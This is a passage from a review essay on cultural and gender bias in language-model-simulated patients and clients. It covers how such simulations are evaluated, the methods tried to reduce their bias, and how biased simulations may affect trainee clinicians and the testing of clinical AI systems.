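Adding variety can make simulated patients less realistic. *The Average Patient* added random noise to the models' answers until they varied as much as real people's, but the added differences bore little relation to how depression varies, and the links between symptoms became much less realistic. On the paper's similarity measure, where 1 would mean the same pattern of links as in real people, the models' scores fell from between 0.13 and 0.61 to between 0.01 and 0.12.

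Another approach is to train a simple classifier to tell simulated answers from real ones with the same total score. If it succeeds, the simulated answers differ from the real ones, even if nobody knew what difference to look for. But the kind of classifier used in *The Average Patient* scores each answer separately and adds up the results, so it would miss a simulator that gave every answer at the right rate but combined them unrealistically.

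### What human raters can see

Researchers more often have people read simulated dialogues and rate them one at a time. Using a form in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, for example, raters judge whether the patient keeps to the facts of the case, has coherent symptoms, seems like an individual, talks like a patient rather than a clinician, and volunteers a realistic amount of information. These are sensible criteria for judging whether a single case is plausible, but a stereotyped patient could do well on all of them because stereotypes are usually coherent.

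Sabour and colleagues had ten people with a background in psychology rate conversations from their simulator, PATIENTACT, and three others. Each person rated 24 conversations, an average of six per simulator, without knowing which simulator had produced them. Such ratings can show that one client resists the therapist more convincingly than another, but six clients are far too few to show that a simulator's female clients disclose too much or that its male clients get angry too often.

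The raters agreed only moderately with one another, with scores of 0.41 to 0.53 across the five qualities they rated, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The same raters had earlier judged the written client profiles to be quite diverse, at 4.2 out of 5. That is some evidence that the profiles weren't copies of one template, but the raters had no real caseload to compare them with.

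### Model judges

A model judge can read thousands of dialogues, which makes it attractive for testing whole populations, but its ratings of how realistic a client is may not match a person's. Sabour and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate the conversations under the same guidelines as the human raters. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.09 to 0.37, depending on the quality being rated.

The disagreement would have changed the simulator's design. Sabour and colleagues tested a version of PATIENTACT without the steps for working out the client's emotional reaction and choosing a behaviour. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

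| Quality | Humans, full version | Humans, stripped-down | GPT-5.4, full version | GPT-5.4, stripped-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.37 | 4.15 | 4.35 | 4.42 |
| Pace of disclosure | 4.15 | 3.75 | 4.42 | 4.75 |
| Quality of resistance | 3.82 | 2.98 | 3.25 | 3.45 |
| Emotional authenticity | 4.15 | 3.65 | 4.17 | 4.35 |
| Realism | 4.15 | 3.55 | 3.85 | 3.92 |

People preferred the full version on every quality, but GPT-5.4 preferred the stripped-down one. Sabour and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 may favour the default style of GPT-4o, the related model that played the clients. If so, it would be poor at detecting inherited bias, because it would favour the fluent, cooperative manner that many simulated clients share. All the conversations were in English, so the gap between human and GPT-5.4 judgements could differ in other languages.

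*PATIENT-Ψ* (2024) used GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to compare a patient simulator with a simpler baseline. The models' ratings of emotional states, conversational styles and unhelpful thoughts showed the opposite trend from experts' ratings.

Model judges do better when they have to label a clearly defined behaviour. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) had models score transcripts of real therapy for qualities such as self-disclosure, emotion and rapport, using definitions from established coding schemes. The models' agreement with trained students ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect, and was about as high as the students' agreement with one another. This suggests that a model could reliably code whether Laura asks Peter to change, even if it can't judge whether she is a realistic wife. The students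 were not clinicians, so the result doesn't show that the models have expert judgement.

The choice of judge still matters. GPT-4o mini agreed poorly with the students about fear, anxiety and depression (all below 0.5), so Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge emotions. A gender-swap test that used GPT-4o mini to detect fear could show a false difference between genders or miss a real one.

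Using different judge models can lead to opposite conclusions about the same text. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small open models judge medical chatbots' answers. By one model's judgments, the chatbots recommended seeing a doctor more often when the question lacked detail, but by another's they did so less often. Both differences were statistically significant.

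High agreement can also be deceptive when a behaviour is rare. Two of the judges agreed on 97.6% of the answers about whether a chatbot had recommended tests or a specialist, mainly because they nearly always said no. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each answer no 98% of the time, they will agree about 96% of the time by chance, so 96% agreement gives a kappa of about 0. For the two judges who agreed on 97.6% of the answers, kappa was 0.000. The average kappa across all comparisons was 0.118, while researchers often require at least 0.60 from human coders. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing their agreement. Newer models would probably agree more, but the precaution takes little effort.

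### When raters misread restraint

Raters can agree and still be wrong if they all make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues warn that models may read culturally normal emotional restraint as disengagement. Human raters could make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues did not measure this misreading, and their anonymized transcripts lacked the details needed to compare cultural groups.

A simulated client may answer a question about her marriage with "We manage, thank you" and wait for the next question. A rater used to talkative clients may give her a low score for disclosure or emotional authenticity. If she is Japanese, the designer may conclude that the simulator plays Japanese clients badly and make her talk more. That would raise her score but might make her less like a real Japanese client.

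Changing only the client's name in a transcript can help reveal bias in the raters. One group could read it with a Japanese name and another with an American name. A consistent difference in ratings would then come from the raters' expectations. But raters who expect everyone to be talkative would give a quiet client the same low score under either name. Detecting that bias would require raters who know how clients in Japan usually speak, or recordings of real sessions there.

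## What has been tried to reduce the bias

Researchers have tried to make simulated patients less biased by rewriting the persona, bringing in experts, borrowing from real conversations and adjusting scores afterwards. They have measured the effect on bias mainly for small prompt changes, such as adding a nationality or asking for diversity, and these have worked poorly. They have tested more elaborate methods only for realism, usually by having people judge one patient or reply at a time, which can't show whether bias has fallen.

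### Label or silence

The obvious first step is to add the patient's culture to the persona, because the model otherwise falls back on its default assumptions. But naming a group may lead the model to portray the patient as a stereotype.

The effect of a label is also hard to predict. Stating a nationality changed little in most of the tests by Haslett and colleagues and by Sakai and colleagues, but in Jeripity Venkata's study it seems to have made advice for Japanese users too collectivist. Designers need data on real patients to tell whether a label has had too little effect or too much.

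Simulated patients can match a real group's average even when they don't resemble the patients in that group. Suppose a simulator is meant to match Parker's Malaysian Chinese patients, 60% of whom had a somatic main complaint, compared with 13% of the Australians. Its patients have a somatic main complaint 13% of the time when the persona doesn't state their background and 95% of the time when it says "Malaysian Chinese". The designer could reach 60% by adding the label to 57% of the personas, but some patients would then follow an Australian pattern and the rest would follow a stereotype.

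Subtler changes to the prompt also have problems. A name like Omar may bring its own associations, and neutral names such as Alex and Jordan leave the model or the trainee to assign a gender. Prompts in the local language clearly helped only one small model. Asking GPT-4 to avoid bias made it invent too many women and too many Black patients.

A more promising approach is to give the model personal details as well as the name of a group. The persona of an elderly Vietnamese woman could specify that her daughter usually speaks for her at the clinic, that she blames her poor sleep on money worries and that she doesn't want the neighbours to know she has come. These details describe one person, and the next Vietnamese patient can have different ones. But choosing these details can introduce a stereotype. The more elaborate methods differ mainly in who or what chooses the details.

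### Cultural formulation in a psychiatric-intake simulator

The fullest design is a simulator that trains an AI system to conduct a psychiatric patient's first interview. Researchers at Google and several universities described it in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, October 2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the patients' cases and Gemini 3 Flash plays the patients.

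The design borrows from the cultural formulation, a method psychiatrists use to find out how a patient's background affects an illness. Instead of guessing from the patient's ethnicity, the clinician asks what the patient calls the problem, what they think caused it, who they have turned to for help and what might make it hard to talk to a clinician. DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, includes an interview guide for this purpose. Schmidgall and colleagues turned the method into instructions for writing patients, covering four domains:

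- **Cultural identity.** This includes ethnicity, language and migration, as well as the strain of adapting to a new country and disagreements between generations.
- **Ideas about distress.** A Latin American patient might describe *susto*, an illness attributed to a fright. A Chinese patient might complain of *shenjing shuairuo*, or weak nerves, the Chinese name for the neurasthenia that Kleinman's patients had. The instructions treat these as ordinary ways of describing distress, not as delusions.
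- **Pressures and supports.** Examples are stigma, religious faith, the authority of elders and distrust of the health system.
- **The relationship with the clinician.** Patients can differ in how much they defer to a doctor and in how formal or fast they expect the conversation to be.

The model has to work these factors into the patient's story and into the rules for what the patient reveals. In one published case, a patient with mania mentions his steroid treatment only after the clinician acknowledges his frustration and explains the medical reason for asking. A similar rule could make a patient who fears gossip hide an earlier breakdown until the clinician has earned some trust, which is closer to real restraint than just describing the patient as "reserved" in the persona.

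To prevent stereotypes, the software chooses a patient's cultural identity independently of the diagnosis:

P(identity and diagnosis) = P(identity) × P(diagnosis)

If 10% of patients belong to a group and 3% have schizophrenia, then 0.3% should be both, or about 145 of the simulator's 48,243 training cases. This safeguard should prevent the kind of error GPT-4 made when it gave nearly every case of sarcoidosis to a Black patient. But it guarantees the right balance only on average. A group with 1% of patients and a diagnosis with 0.5% would be expected to share only two or three cases, and could share none. Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that some imbalance may remain, but they did not audit it.

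Independent sampling also removes real differences in how common an illness is across groups. That may be reasonable for training an AI clinician not to judge by ethnicity, but it makes the simulated population less like the real one.

The safeguard also covers only the diagnosis. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the patient's family, work, history and attitudes after receiving both the identity and the diagnosis. If the model associates a group with domineering fathers or distrust of doctors, it can still write these into the case.

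Another instruction requires patients from the same culture to differ in how far they have adapted to the surrounding culture, how much they know about health and how attached they are to tradition. This addresses the right problem, but a model that writes one patient at a time can't easily balance each new one against the earlier ones, as GPT-4-mini's 186 Johns showed. The simulator draws personality traits as random numbers, which forces patients to differ, but relies on written instructions for attachment to tradition. Its automatic checks measure the diversity of each batch and remove near-copies by comparing short runs of characters. This comparison would catch a duplicated case but would probably miss the same stereotype in different words.

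A panel of 54 psychiatrists audited the 128 cases that Schmidgall and colleagues had prepared to evaluate the AI clinician. Three psychiatrists independently reviewed each case. The panel approved 89 cases in the first round, asked for changes to 38 and rejected one. After two more rounds, 127 remained.

The audit is weaker evidence on culture than these numbers might suggest. None of the review form's eight criteria was specifically about culture, so reviewers had to consider stereotypes under clinical realism and harmful content. The panel reported 26 ethnic backgrounds, but 48 of its members lived in the United States, and the researchers did not match reviewers to the cultures they reviewed. A psychiatrist who had never met a patient with *susto* could have approved a case about it. The reviewers agreed closely, but they might have shared a mistaken picture. Schmidgall and colleagues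 say that clinicians finding the portrayals plausible is not enough, and that members of the communities should check them. Clinicians did not individually review the training cases, which went through only the automatic checks.

The published outcomes measure the AI clinician, so they don't show that the simulated patients are less biased. The trained clinician beat its untrained version in 76.7% of paired interviews with psychiatrists playing patients. To test the cultural design, Schmidgall and colleagues would have had to generate the same patients with and without the cultural instructions and compare both sets with real patients, which they did not do. They also held all their interviews in English and based their standards on American practice.

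One of their comparisons does bear on realism, because psychiatrists and the simulator both played the patients in 60 of the cases. The trained AI clinician took a median of 60 turns to interview the psychiatrists and 16 to interview the simulated patients, and the same automatic grader scored it higher with the simulated patients. The two settings used different interfaces, and psychiatrists playing patients may not behave quite like real ones. But the result fits the common complaint that simulated patients are too easy to interview, even though the ones in this comparison had detailed rules about what to withhold.

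### A catalogue of local possibilities

In the psychiatric-intake simulator, a language model decides what an idiom or a family tradition means for a particular patient. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, another study from October 2026, simulates patients for interviews in Persian and leaves more of this interpretation to a local expert.

A psychologist on the team wrote a catalogue of 195 descriptions of social and cultural possibilities in 16 areas, including family involvement, seeking help, ways of expressing distress, and privacy and reputation. For each clinical case, a language model reads a short index, picks two to five entries that suit the case and gives its reasons. Software then retrieves the psychologist's full descriptions, so the model doesn't have to rely on its own idea of, for example, what reputation means to an Iranian family.

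In another call, the model uses these descriptions as optional guidance when writing the patient's story. A description can influence how a patient talks about a problem, but it doesn't count as evidence that the patient belongs to a particular group. The instructions also forbid the model to invent an ethnicity, religion or disability that the case doesn't support. A patient can therefore worry about what the neighbours will think without the model making her a "traditional woman" in every other respect. This partly resolves the dilemma, because the persona gains cultural content without a label.

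Two psychology experts interviewed patients played by GPT-5.6 Terra. Each of the 30 cases had a full version and a version that gave the model only the clinical case, and the experts did not know which version they were talking to. The average quality rating was 4.50 out of 5 for the full version and 3.83 for the case-only version. The experts noted artificial expression in two of the 30 full-version interviews, compared with 12 of the case-only interviews.

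Ratings rose on all eight qualities, including cultural and social authenticity. This is an encouraging result and the only direct rating of culture in these tests of elaborate methods, but the largest gains were in how naturally patients spoke and how realistically they disclosed information. The full version also added a personality, a list of facts and rules for disclosure, so it is unclear from the ratings how much the catalogue contributed. Each conversation had only one rater, and the researchers say they have not evaluated fairness.

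Bias could still enter through the model's choice of entries. If the model picked "privacy and reputation" mostly for women and "reluctance to seek help" mostly for men, it could reproduce gender roles using the psychologist's own words. A simple check would be to count how often the model picks each entry for women and for men.

The collection also underrepresents people aged 45 or over, who make up only three of its 212 accepted patients. A designer could carefully adapt every patient to local culture and still leave out a generation whose ideas about family and illness may differ from those of younger people. Because the catalogue is specific to its setting, local experts would have to revise its contents before the method could be used elsewhere, and researchers would have to test the new patients.

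Jia and Qi propose a related approach for China. They would write Chinese communication norms into the prompts and have experts in medical humanities and cross-cultural communication regularly review samples of the dialogue. Human reviewers would check sensitive scenarios first, such as end-of-life decisions. Jia and Qi report no test of these measures.

Norms can also be a poor guide to behaviour. Jia and Qi want simulated patients to reflect the traditional Chinese expectation that patients and doctors trust each other. Yet in the survey they cite, Chinese patients reported poorer communication with their doctors than British patients did. A prompt based on how patients and doctors ought to treat each other could make simulated patients more trusting than real ones.

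### Turning criticism into rules

Many counsellors can tell that a simulated client sounds wrong but don't know how to write a better prompt. *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets them chat with a client played by GPT-4 and praise, criticize or rewrite its replies. A language model turns this feedback into a general rule, such as responding to encouragement with doubt, and the client follows the rule from then on.

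In a pilot, GPT-4 often broke the rules or sounded awkward, and Louie and colleagues judged 55 of its 276 replies (20%) unsatisfactory. Sometimes the model couldn't follow several rules at once, and sometimes it applied a rule in the wrong situation, for example by expressing doubt about encouragement that nobody had given. They added a checking step, in which the software splits each rule into yes-or-no questions, selects those that apply to the latest remark and has the model rewrite the reply if it fails any of them. On 40 difficult replies, counsellors judged that the new version followed the rules better in 35% of cases and the old version in 5%, with the rest tied.

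In the main study, 25 counselling experts each created one client with rules and one with only a written scenario. They rated the clients with rules 0.80 points more authentic on a seven-point scale. The difference was only 0.31 points when five of the counsellors judged transcripts without knowing which version they were reading. The smaller figure is probably more reliable, because the creators had a personal interest in their rules.

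Rules can correct the general habits of simulated clients. Some counsellors had described their client as "reluctant" or "not talkative" in the scenario, but GPT-4 did not follow these descriptions until it was given rules. Of the 25 clients, 14 had rules about being brief and 14 had rules about hesitating to seek help.

The experts' rules also contradicted one another. Nine clients had rules to be disorganized and conflicted, while others had rules to be concise and direct. Twelve had to ask for advice, and three had to avoid looking for solutions. Real clients vary in these ways too, which is a good reason not to merge everyone's rules into one standard client. Because of this variation, counsellors in the pilot had found the request for a "realistic" client confusing. Louie and colleagues then asked them to recreate a difficult case they remembered.

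Basing each client on a remembered person may add variety, but the cases that counsellors remember as difficult are not a representative sample. Experts can also turn their own stereotypes into rules. If a counsellor believes that men never admit to sadness, the tool can store this as a rule and check every reply against it, so better rule-following would make the bias more consistent. Louie and colleagues tested whether the clients were realistic but did not compare them by gender or culture.

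### Personas written with people who have had the condition

Psychiatrists, psychologists and counsellors supplied the expertise for these simulators. People who have had the simulated condition know some things that clinicians don't. They may remember what they didn't tell the doctor at the first appointment, which words they used at home and what finally made them ask for help.

A participatory project could recruit several people from the same community who have had depression. They would write or correct personas, talk to the simulated patients and mark anything they would never have said themselves. If they disagreed, the designers could keep their versions as separate patients instead of averaging them. The Roleplay-doh tool might suit this, because its users give feedback in ordinary language and nothing in its design is specific to counsellors.

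This approach would provide the community check that Schmidgall and colleagues call for, but neither their study nor the other two tested it. A fair test would compare personas written by patients with personas written by clinicians, using the same foundation model and the same kinds of cases. Other members of the community could rate the simulated patients without knowing who wrote them. To measure bias, the researchers would also need to compare whole sets of simulated patients with real patients.

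Basing personas on volunteers' accounts can also introduce bias. People who volunteer to write about their depression are probably more open about it than those who hide it from their families. They may also describe it with hindsight. Someone who now says "I was grieving and couldn't admit it" may have told the doctor only about headaches. A persona based on the later explanation could give the simulated patient too much insight, unless the writer separates what they know now from what they could say then.

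### Learning from real conversations

Designers can use recordings of real consultations to train a foundation model further, or they can put information from the recordings in the prompt. Jia and Qi note that further training can make a simulated patient more consistent but needs a lot of good data and may make varied personalities harder to produce. Their own system uses only prompts.

Privacy is a major obstacle to using real patient data. Louie and colleagues considered it infeasible to train on real therapy transcripts because they are so hard to obtain. Jia and Qi point out that Chinese courts have warned against teaching with poorly anonymized patient information, and that a patient may be identifiable from a combination of details. The details that make a conversation culturally specific, such as a dialect, a village custom or a quarrel over an inheritance, can also identify the speaker.

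In *Words Caught in the Heart*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a client's previous dialogue to copy how that person talks. They argue that clients often feel distress before they can explain it, but that simulated clients explain it too well because their personas contain a clinician's analysis.

The Pandora system first estimates how the therapist's latest remark affects the client's feelings, trust and defensiveness. It then decides how the client understands the situation and what the client wants to say. A separate component, the expression planner, decides how to say it, using a profile of the client's own lines, including their usual length, how openly they express emotion and how often they contain hedges such as "maybe". In one example, a client whose supervisor hasn't answered a message guesses that the supervisor may be upset, without explaining a lifelong fear of rejection.

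Basing a simulated client on a real person can avoid the choice between labelling the client's culture and leaving it out. If the simulated client speaks briefly and hesitantly, it is because the real person did, not because the persona says "Chinese". In principle, a talkative client from the same city would get a different profile.

Xiao and colleagues tested Pandora on 115 cases (97 Chinese and 18 English). Four evaluators judged single client lines from 45 of the cases and thought 7.2% of Pandora's lines sounded AI-written, compared with 43.3–67.2% for five other simulators. The figure was 35.6% for Pandora without the expression planner and 4.4% for the source dialogues. Pandora's wording was also the closest to the original clients', which is less surprising because the planner's profiles come from the same clients' lines.

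The evaluators were all co-authors, and short excerpts can't show how a client behaves over a whole session. Still, the drop from 35.6% to 7.2% is good evidence that planning the wording separately makes a client sound less artificial. The study has no comparison by gender or culture, so it doesn't show whether this also reduces bias.

The source material also limits what Pandora can learn about Chinese clients. To protect privacy, the creators of the Chinese dataset masked clients' lines and had a language model reconstruct them, so Pandora imitated lines that were partly written by a model. In a similarly rewritten Chinese collection that Qi and Inaba examined, clients disclosed deep feelings too readily. A simulator could therefore match such dialogues perfectly and still be too open.

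The selection of cases may have added to this problem. Xiao and colleagues started with 5,754 dialogues, required at least 24 exchanges and 500 characters from the client, and then chose those in which the client gradually revealed psychological patterns and deeper causes. These criteria make sense for a study of disclosure, but they exclude clients who give short answers about headaches and never discuss deeper causes. Simulators already have trouble portraying such clients, and they can't learn to do so from examples of talkative clients alone.

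Real records can supply symptoms as well as wording. In *The Average Patient*, real symptom profiles made the simulated patients more varied. But designers need records from every group they want to simulate, and people who never see a doctor have none. Their ways of describing illness may also differ most from those the model already produces.

### Correcting scores afterwards

If a simulator's patients fill in questionnaires, a designer might leave the patients alone and correct their scores. When women score 4 points too high on average, for instance, the designer could subtract 4 from every woman's score. Patients have several attributes at once, so the designer might estimate a correction for each and add them together:

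error for a low-income woman = overall error + adjustment for women + adjustment for low income

This formula is correct only if low income changes the model's error by the same amount for women as for men. The table gives an invented example in which it doesn't, showing how many points a model overstates depression by in four groups of equal size.

| | High income | Low income | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
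| Men | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Women | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Average | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The overall error is 4 points. The average error for women is 1 point above that, and for people with low incomes it is 2 points above the overall error, so the formula predicts an error of 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 points for low-income women. Their real error is 8, so their scores are still 1 point too high after the correction. Scores for high-income men are also 1 point too high, while scores for low-income men and high-income women are 1 point too low.

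The averages for men, women, high-income patients and low-income patients are now exactly right, but the average for every combination of gender and income is still wrong. An audit that checked one attribute at a time would find no error.

Changing one attribute at a time from a single starting group, as in a counterfactual swap, can give an even worse correction. If the starting group is high-income men, whose error is 2 points, being a woman adds nothing to the error and having a low income adds 2 points. The designer would therefore predict an error of 4 points for low-income women, when the actual error is 8.

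A separate correction for each combination would solve this problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Covering six countries would turn Keough's 120 groups into 720, and each would need reliable data from real people, which Keough lacked even for transgender Americans as a whole. The corrections might also fail if the designer changed models, because the models in Keough's audit differed in whether Black or White personas had higher depression scores.

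Correct group averages would not make the individual patients realistic either. Subtracting 4 points from a patient's score of 3 gives an impossible −1. Subtraction also doesn't help trainees, who never see the score and would still hear a simulated woman say that she can't sleep, eat or concentrate.

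## What biased simulations may do to trainees and tested systems

If a simulation gives a slanted picture of some group, trainees who learn from it may misread real patients. *An Agentic AI Framework for Training General Practitioner Student Skills* (2025) raises this concern about students who practise on stereotyped symptoms, but does not measure the effect.

Several studies have measured slants in simulated patients, mostly in older or smaller models. Experiments also show that practice with simulated patients can change how trainees behave, but they did not test whether trainees pick up a cultural or gender bias. There is hardly any evidence on whether such effects carry over to real patients. *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, a 2026 review of dental education, found no study that followed learners from practice with AI to real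 patients. The effects could also fade, since a trainee used to talkative simulated clients may adjust after a few weeks with real ones.

### What trainees learn from practice

The best evidence on the second link is a randomized study of 94 novice counsellors in the United States and the United Kingdom by Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026), *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* The simulated clients ran on GPT-4o and followed rules written with experienced counsellors, as in Roleplay-doh. Each participant chatted with one client for 10 minutes, practised with a second for 20 and chatted with a third for 10. During the practice, one group could read AI-generated feedback on each of their messages, with an example of a better reply.

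Small language models then labelled the skills in the first and last chats, with moderate accuracy. One skill was reflection, which means saying back to clients something they have expressed. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of a counsellor's messages that showed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 |
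| Good reflections | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 |

Trainees who received feedback improved their reflections and questions, while those who only practiced showed no clear improvement in either and their empathy fell. The empathy result is the firmest because chance would rarely produce a 15-point gap between the groups. The group differences in reflections and questions could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that feedback caused those gains. The third client was less open about feelings than the earlier ones, which may have lowered empathy scores, but both groups faced the same client.

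Louie, Shah and colleagues attribute the pattern to the clients' reactions. The clients had instructions to resist suggestions, and both groups of counsellors made fewer poor ones. But the clients reacted to empathic remarks the same way as to other remarks, so counsellors without feedback had little reason to keep making empathic remarks. In the study by Gong and colleagues, clients played by GPT-4o also hardly responded to the counsellor's emotion.

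A bias could reach trainees in the same way. If simulated women calmed down when reassured and simulated men only when given a plan, a trainee might learn to reassure women and advise men without hearing a stereotype. The counsellor study did not look for this. *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) likewise warns that trainees may work towards whatever its simulated client rewards. It adds that the client carries over any demographic imbalance in the therapy sessions it was modelled on.

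Trainees may not notice what they are learning. Participants who received no feedback became more confident in skills such as listening and reflecting, while their empathy fell. At least 88 of the 94 participants rated each client as authentic. But one participant objected that the client politely refused every suggestion, while real people often praise an idea just to end the conversation. A trainee who has met only open refusals might take a real patient's polite agreement at face value.

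The study provides little direct evidence about culture. Its three clients came from American counsellors, and Louie, Shah and colleagues call the scenarios primarily Western. They tested the counsellors on another simulated client within the same 75-minute session, so the results don't show whether the changes last or carry over to real patients.

In *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 22 of 50 medical students to practise with SimPatient, running on GPT-4o mini, in addition to their usual training. Over the year, these students' scores in communication exams rose by 11 points relative to the pass mark, compared with 6 for the others. The 95% interval for the extra gain ran from −14 to 22 points, so the practice may have helped, made no difference or done harm. The exams did not measure whether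 students treated some groups of patients differently from others.

### Counsellors adapt to the client

Trainees change how they talk within a single session. Rudolph and colleagues compared German chats in which students played the client with chats in which Mixtral did, and they also analysed the counsellors' side. Counsellors devoted 36% of their sentences to reflecting on and clarifying facts when Mixtral played the client, compared with 26% when a student did. They devoted 12% to steering the conversation with Mixtral, compared with 23% with a student. The share devoted to helping solve the problem was about the same (19% with Mixtral and 18% with a student).

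Counsellors also asked student clients more detailed follow-up questions, such as how someone had joined the client's circle of friends. A client who presents the whole problem at once leaves less to ask, so trainees who meet mainly such clients, like the agreeable Omar, get less practice at drawing out someone who holds back. If real clients in some groups hold back more often, these trainees may serve those groups less well, although the comparison did not test this.

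Part of the difference may be unrelated to the clients. Steering included practical remarks about how long the chat would last and whose turn it was to write, and the two sets of chats took place on different platforms with partly different students. Both sets were role-plays, so they don't show how the counsellors would talk to a real client.

### Clinical AI tested on easy patients

A clinical AI system may pass its tests without meeting the patients it would fail. Suppose an AI interviewer recognizes depression in 95% of depressed patients who mention sadness, but in only 50% of those who mention just headaches and poor sleep. If 98% of the simulated patients mention sadness, it will recognize:

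0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 50% ≈ 94%

In a clinic where only 40% of depressed patients mention sadness, it will recognize:

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 50% = 68%

Testing the system on ten thousand more patients from the same simulator would make the 94% figure more precise but no closer to 68%. Uniform patients can also hide a system's inability to tell symptoms apart, as in *The Average Patient*.

The closest measurements of this problem come from online shopping. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria ask an AI agent running on GPT-4o to do things such as return an order. The researchers chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded with simulated customers (0%, 20% and so on up to 100%). For each group of people, they then calculated how far the simulated results were from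 the real ones:

error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of the people's tasks at that level. The vertical bars remove the sign of each difference, so an overestimate at one level can't cancel an underestimate at another.

The error was 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. Five runs per task give only a rough estimate of the success rate, so some error would appear even with perfect simulated customers. But this imprecision can't easily explain the difference between the groups, because both received tasks from the same set.

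The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of the standard dialect and 39.4% with speakers of the other. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. With simulated customers, the average was 50% by design, since the tasks were spread evenly over the six levels. That figure was less than one point off for the first group but about 11 points too high for the second. Simulated customers were also a poor stand-in for people in India, but the agent's success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

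The simulated customers used polite expressions in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for real customers. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 62% of the failures with real customers to the customer alone, compared with 40% of the failures with simulated ones. Real customers misunderstood things or followed the instructions only partly. A clinical system has to cope with patients who do the same, but tests with simulated patients may rarely include such behavior.

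*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the full version of the same benchmark. The simulated users were again too cooperative and uniform, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Neither study involved patients. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that differences in personal style and culture may matter more in longer conversations, such as those in healthcare, but say this needs testing.

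Basing simulated users on real people can reduce the problem. *SIM-UT* (2026) did this to test chatbots that advise people in Kenya, South Africa and India on how urgently they need care. Its personas were based on real conversations, and local teams checked them. The paper still calls for live monitoring after launch, because real users vary in language and literacy and their conversations are longer and more varied than the simulated ones.

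### Actors and classmates as the baseline

Alternatives to patients played by language models have biases too. Human actors, for example, fill gaps in a case much as a model does. In *Experiences of simulated patients in providing feedback in communication skills teaching*, a 2022 study, actors reported that their scripts gave the clinical facts but little about the person, so they improvised the patient's personality and social situation. The details they improvise are also default assumptions, but they come from the actor's experience instead of training text.

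Casting limits the range of patients further. *Developing standardized patient-based cases for communication training* notes that the patients' age, ethnicity and gender expression depend largely on which actors are available. According to *Simulation for Teaching on Racial Microaggressions and Bystander Intervention*, schools usually hire locally, which can leave them with a homogeneous group. *Developing Disability-Focused Pre-Health and Health Professions Curricula* warns that actors without disabilities can reduce disabled patients to stereotypes. Classmates who practise on one another probably cover even fewer backgrounds, because most are young and all are in higher education.

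Elhilali and colleagues add that actors are hard to arrange for cases that involve foreign languages, children or very distressing subjects such as domestic violence. Their simulator lets teachers specify a patient's cultural background, command of the language and social support. Newer versions of SimPatient systematically vary patients' demographics and social circumstances.

None of this evidence shows whether actors or models stereotype more, but the consequences may differ. An actor's assumptions affect the students at one school, while biases in a popular foundation model can affect students wherever a simulator uses it. However, designers can run a model thousands of times to look for a bias, which is impossible with an actor.

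Cross-cultural training with actors has produced modest measured gains. In *Bridging the cultural divide*, Walkowska, Przymuszała and colleagues (2025) gave 70 Polish medical students a 15-hour course with five acted scenarios. The patients included a distressed Ukrainian refugee and a pregnant Muslim woman who wanted to fast during Ramadan. A Thai medical student played a Thai patient, and a member of the local Muslim community advised on the Ramadan case.

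The students' average score on an intercultural sensitivity questionnaire rose from 91.6 to 92.6 out of 120. They also rated themselves higher on all 20 listed abilities, such as working with an interpreter. The study had no control group, and most students only watched the scenarios.

Scores for respect for cultural differences fell slightly, from 25.7 to 24.9 out of 30, which may be chance. Walkowska and colleagues suggest a link to the scenario in which a Jehovah's Witness refused a blood transfusion for his injured son. Some students may never have met a Jehovah's Witness outside the course, and the only one in it endangered a child. A simulator could easily add ten more Jehovah's Witnesses who come in with a cough or a sprained ankle, but this would help only if the model didn't bring up blood transfusions in every conversation.

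### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair trial would randomly assign trainees to practise with simulated patients or actors, using the same cases and practice time. Both groups would need the same kind of feedback, because feedback greatly affected empathy in the counsellor study. The trial could hide who plays the patient if everyone types. In *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents*, 20 medical students met simulated patients and human volunteers through the same text interface, which hid whether each patient was simulated or human. That experiment compared realism, usability and educational value, but did not measure cultural bias.

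A third group could practise with a corrected version of the same simulator to isolate the effect of bias. For example, if the original made women more anxious than real women patients are, the corrected version would match their anxiety to data on real women and change nothing else.

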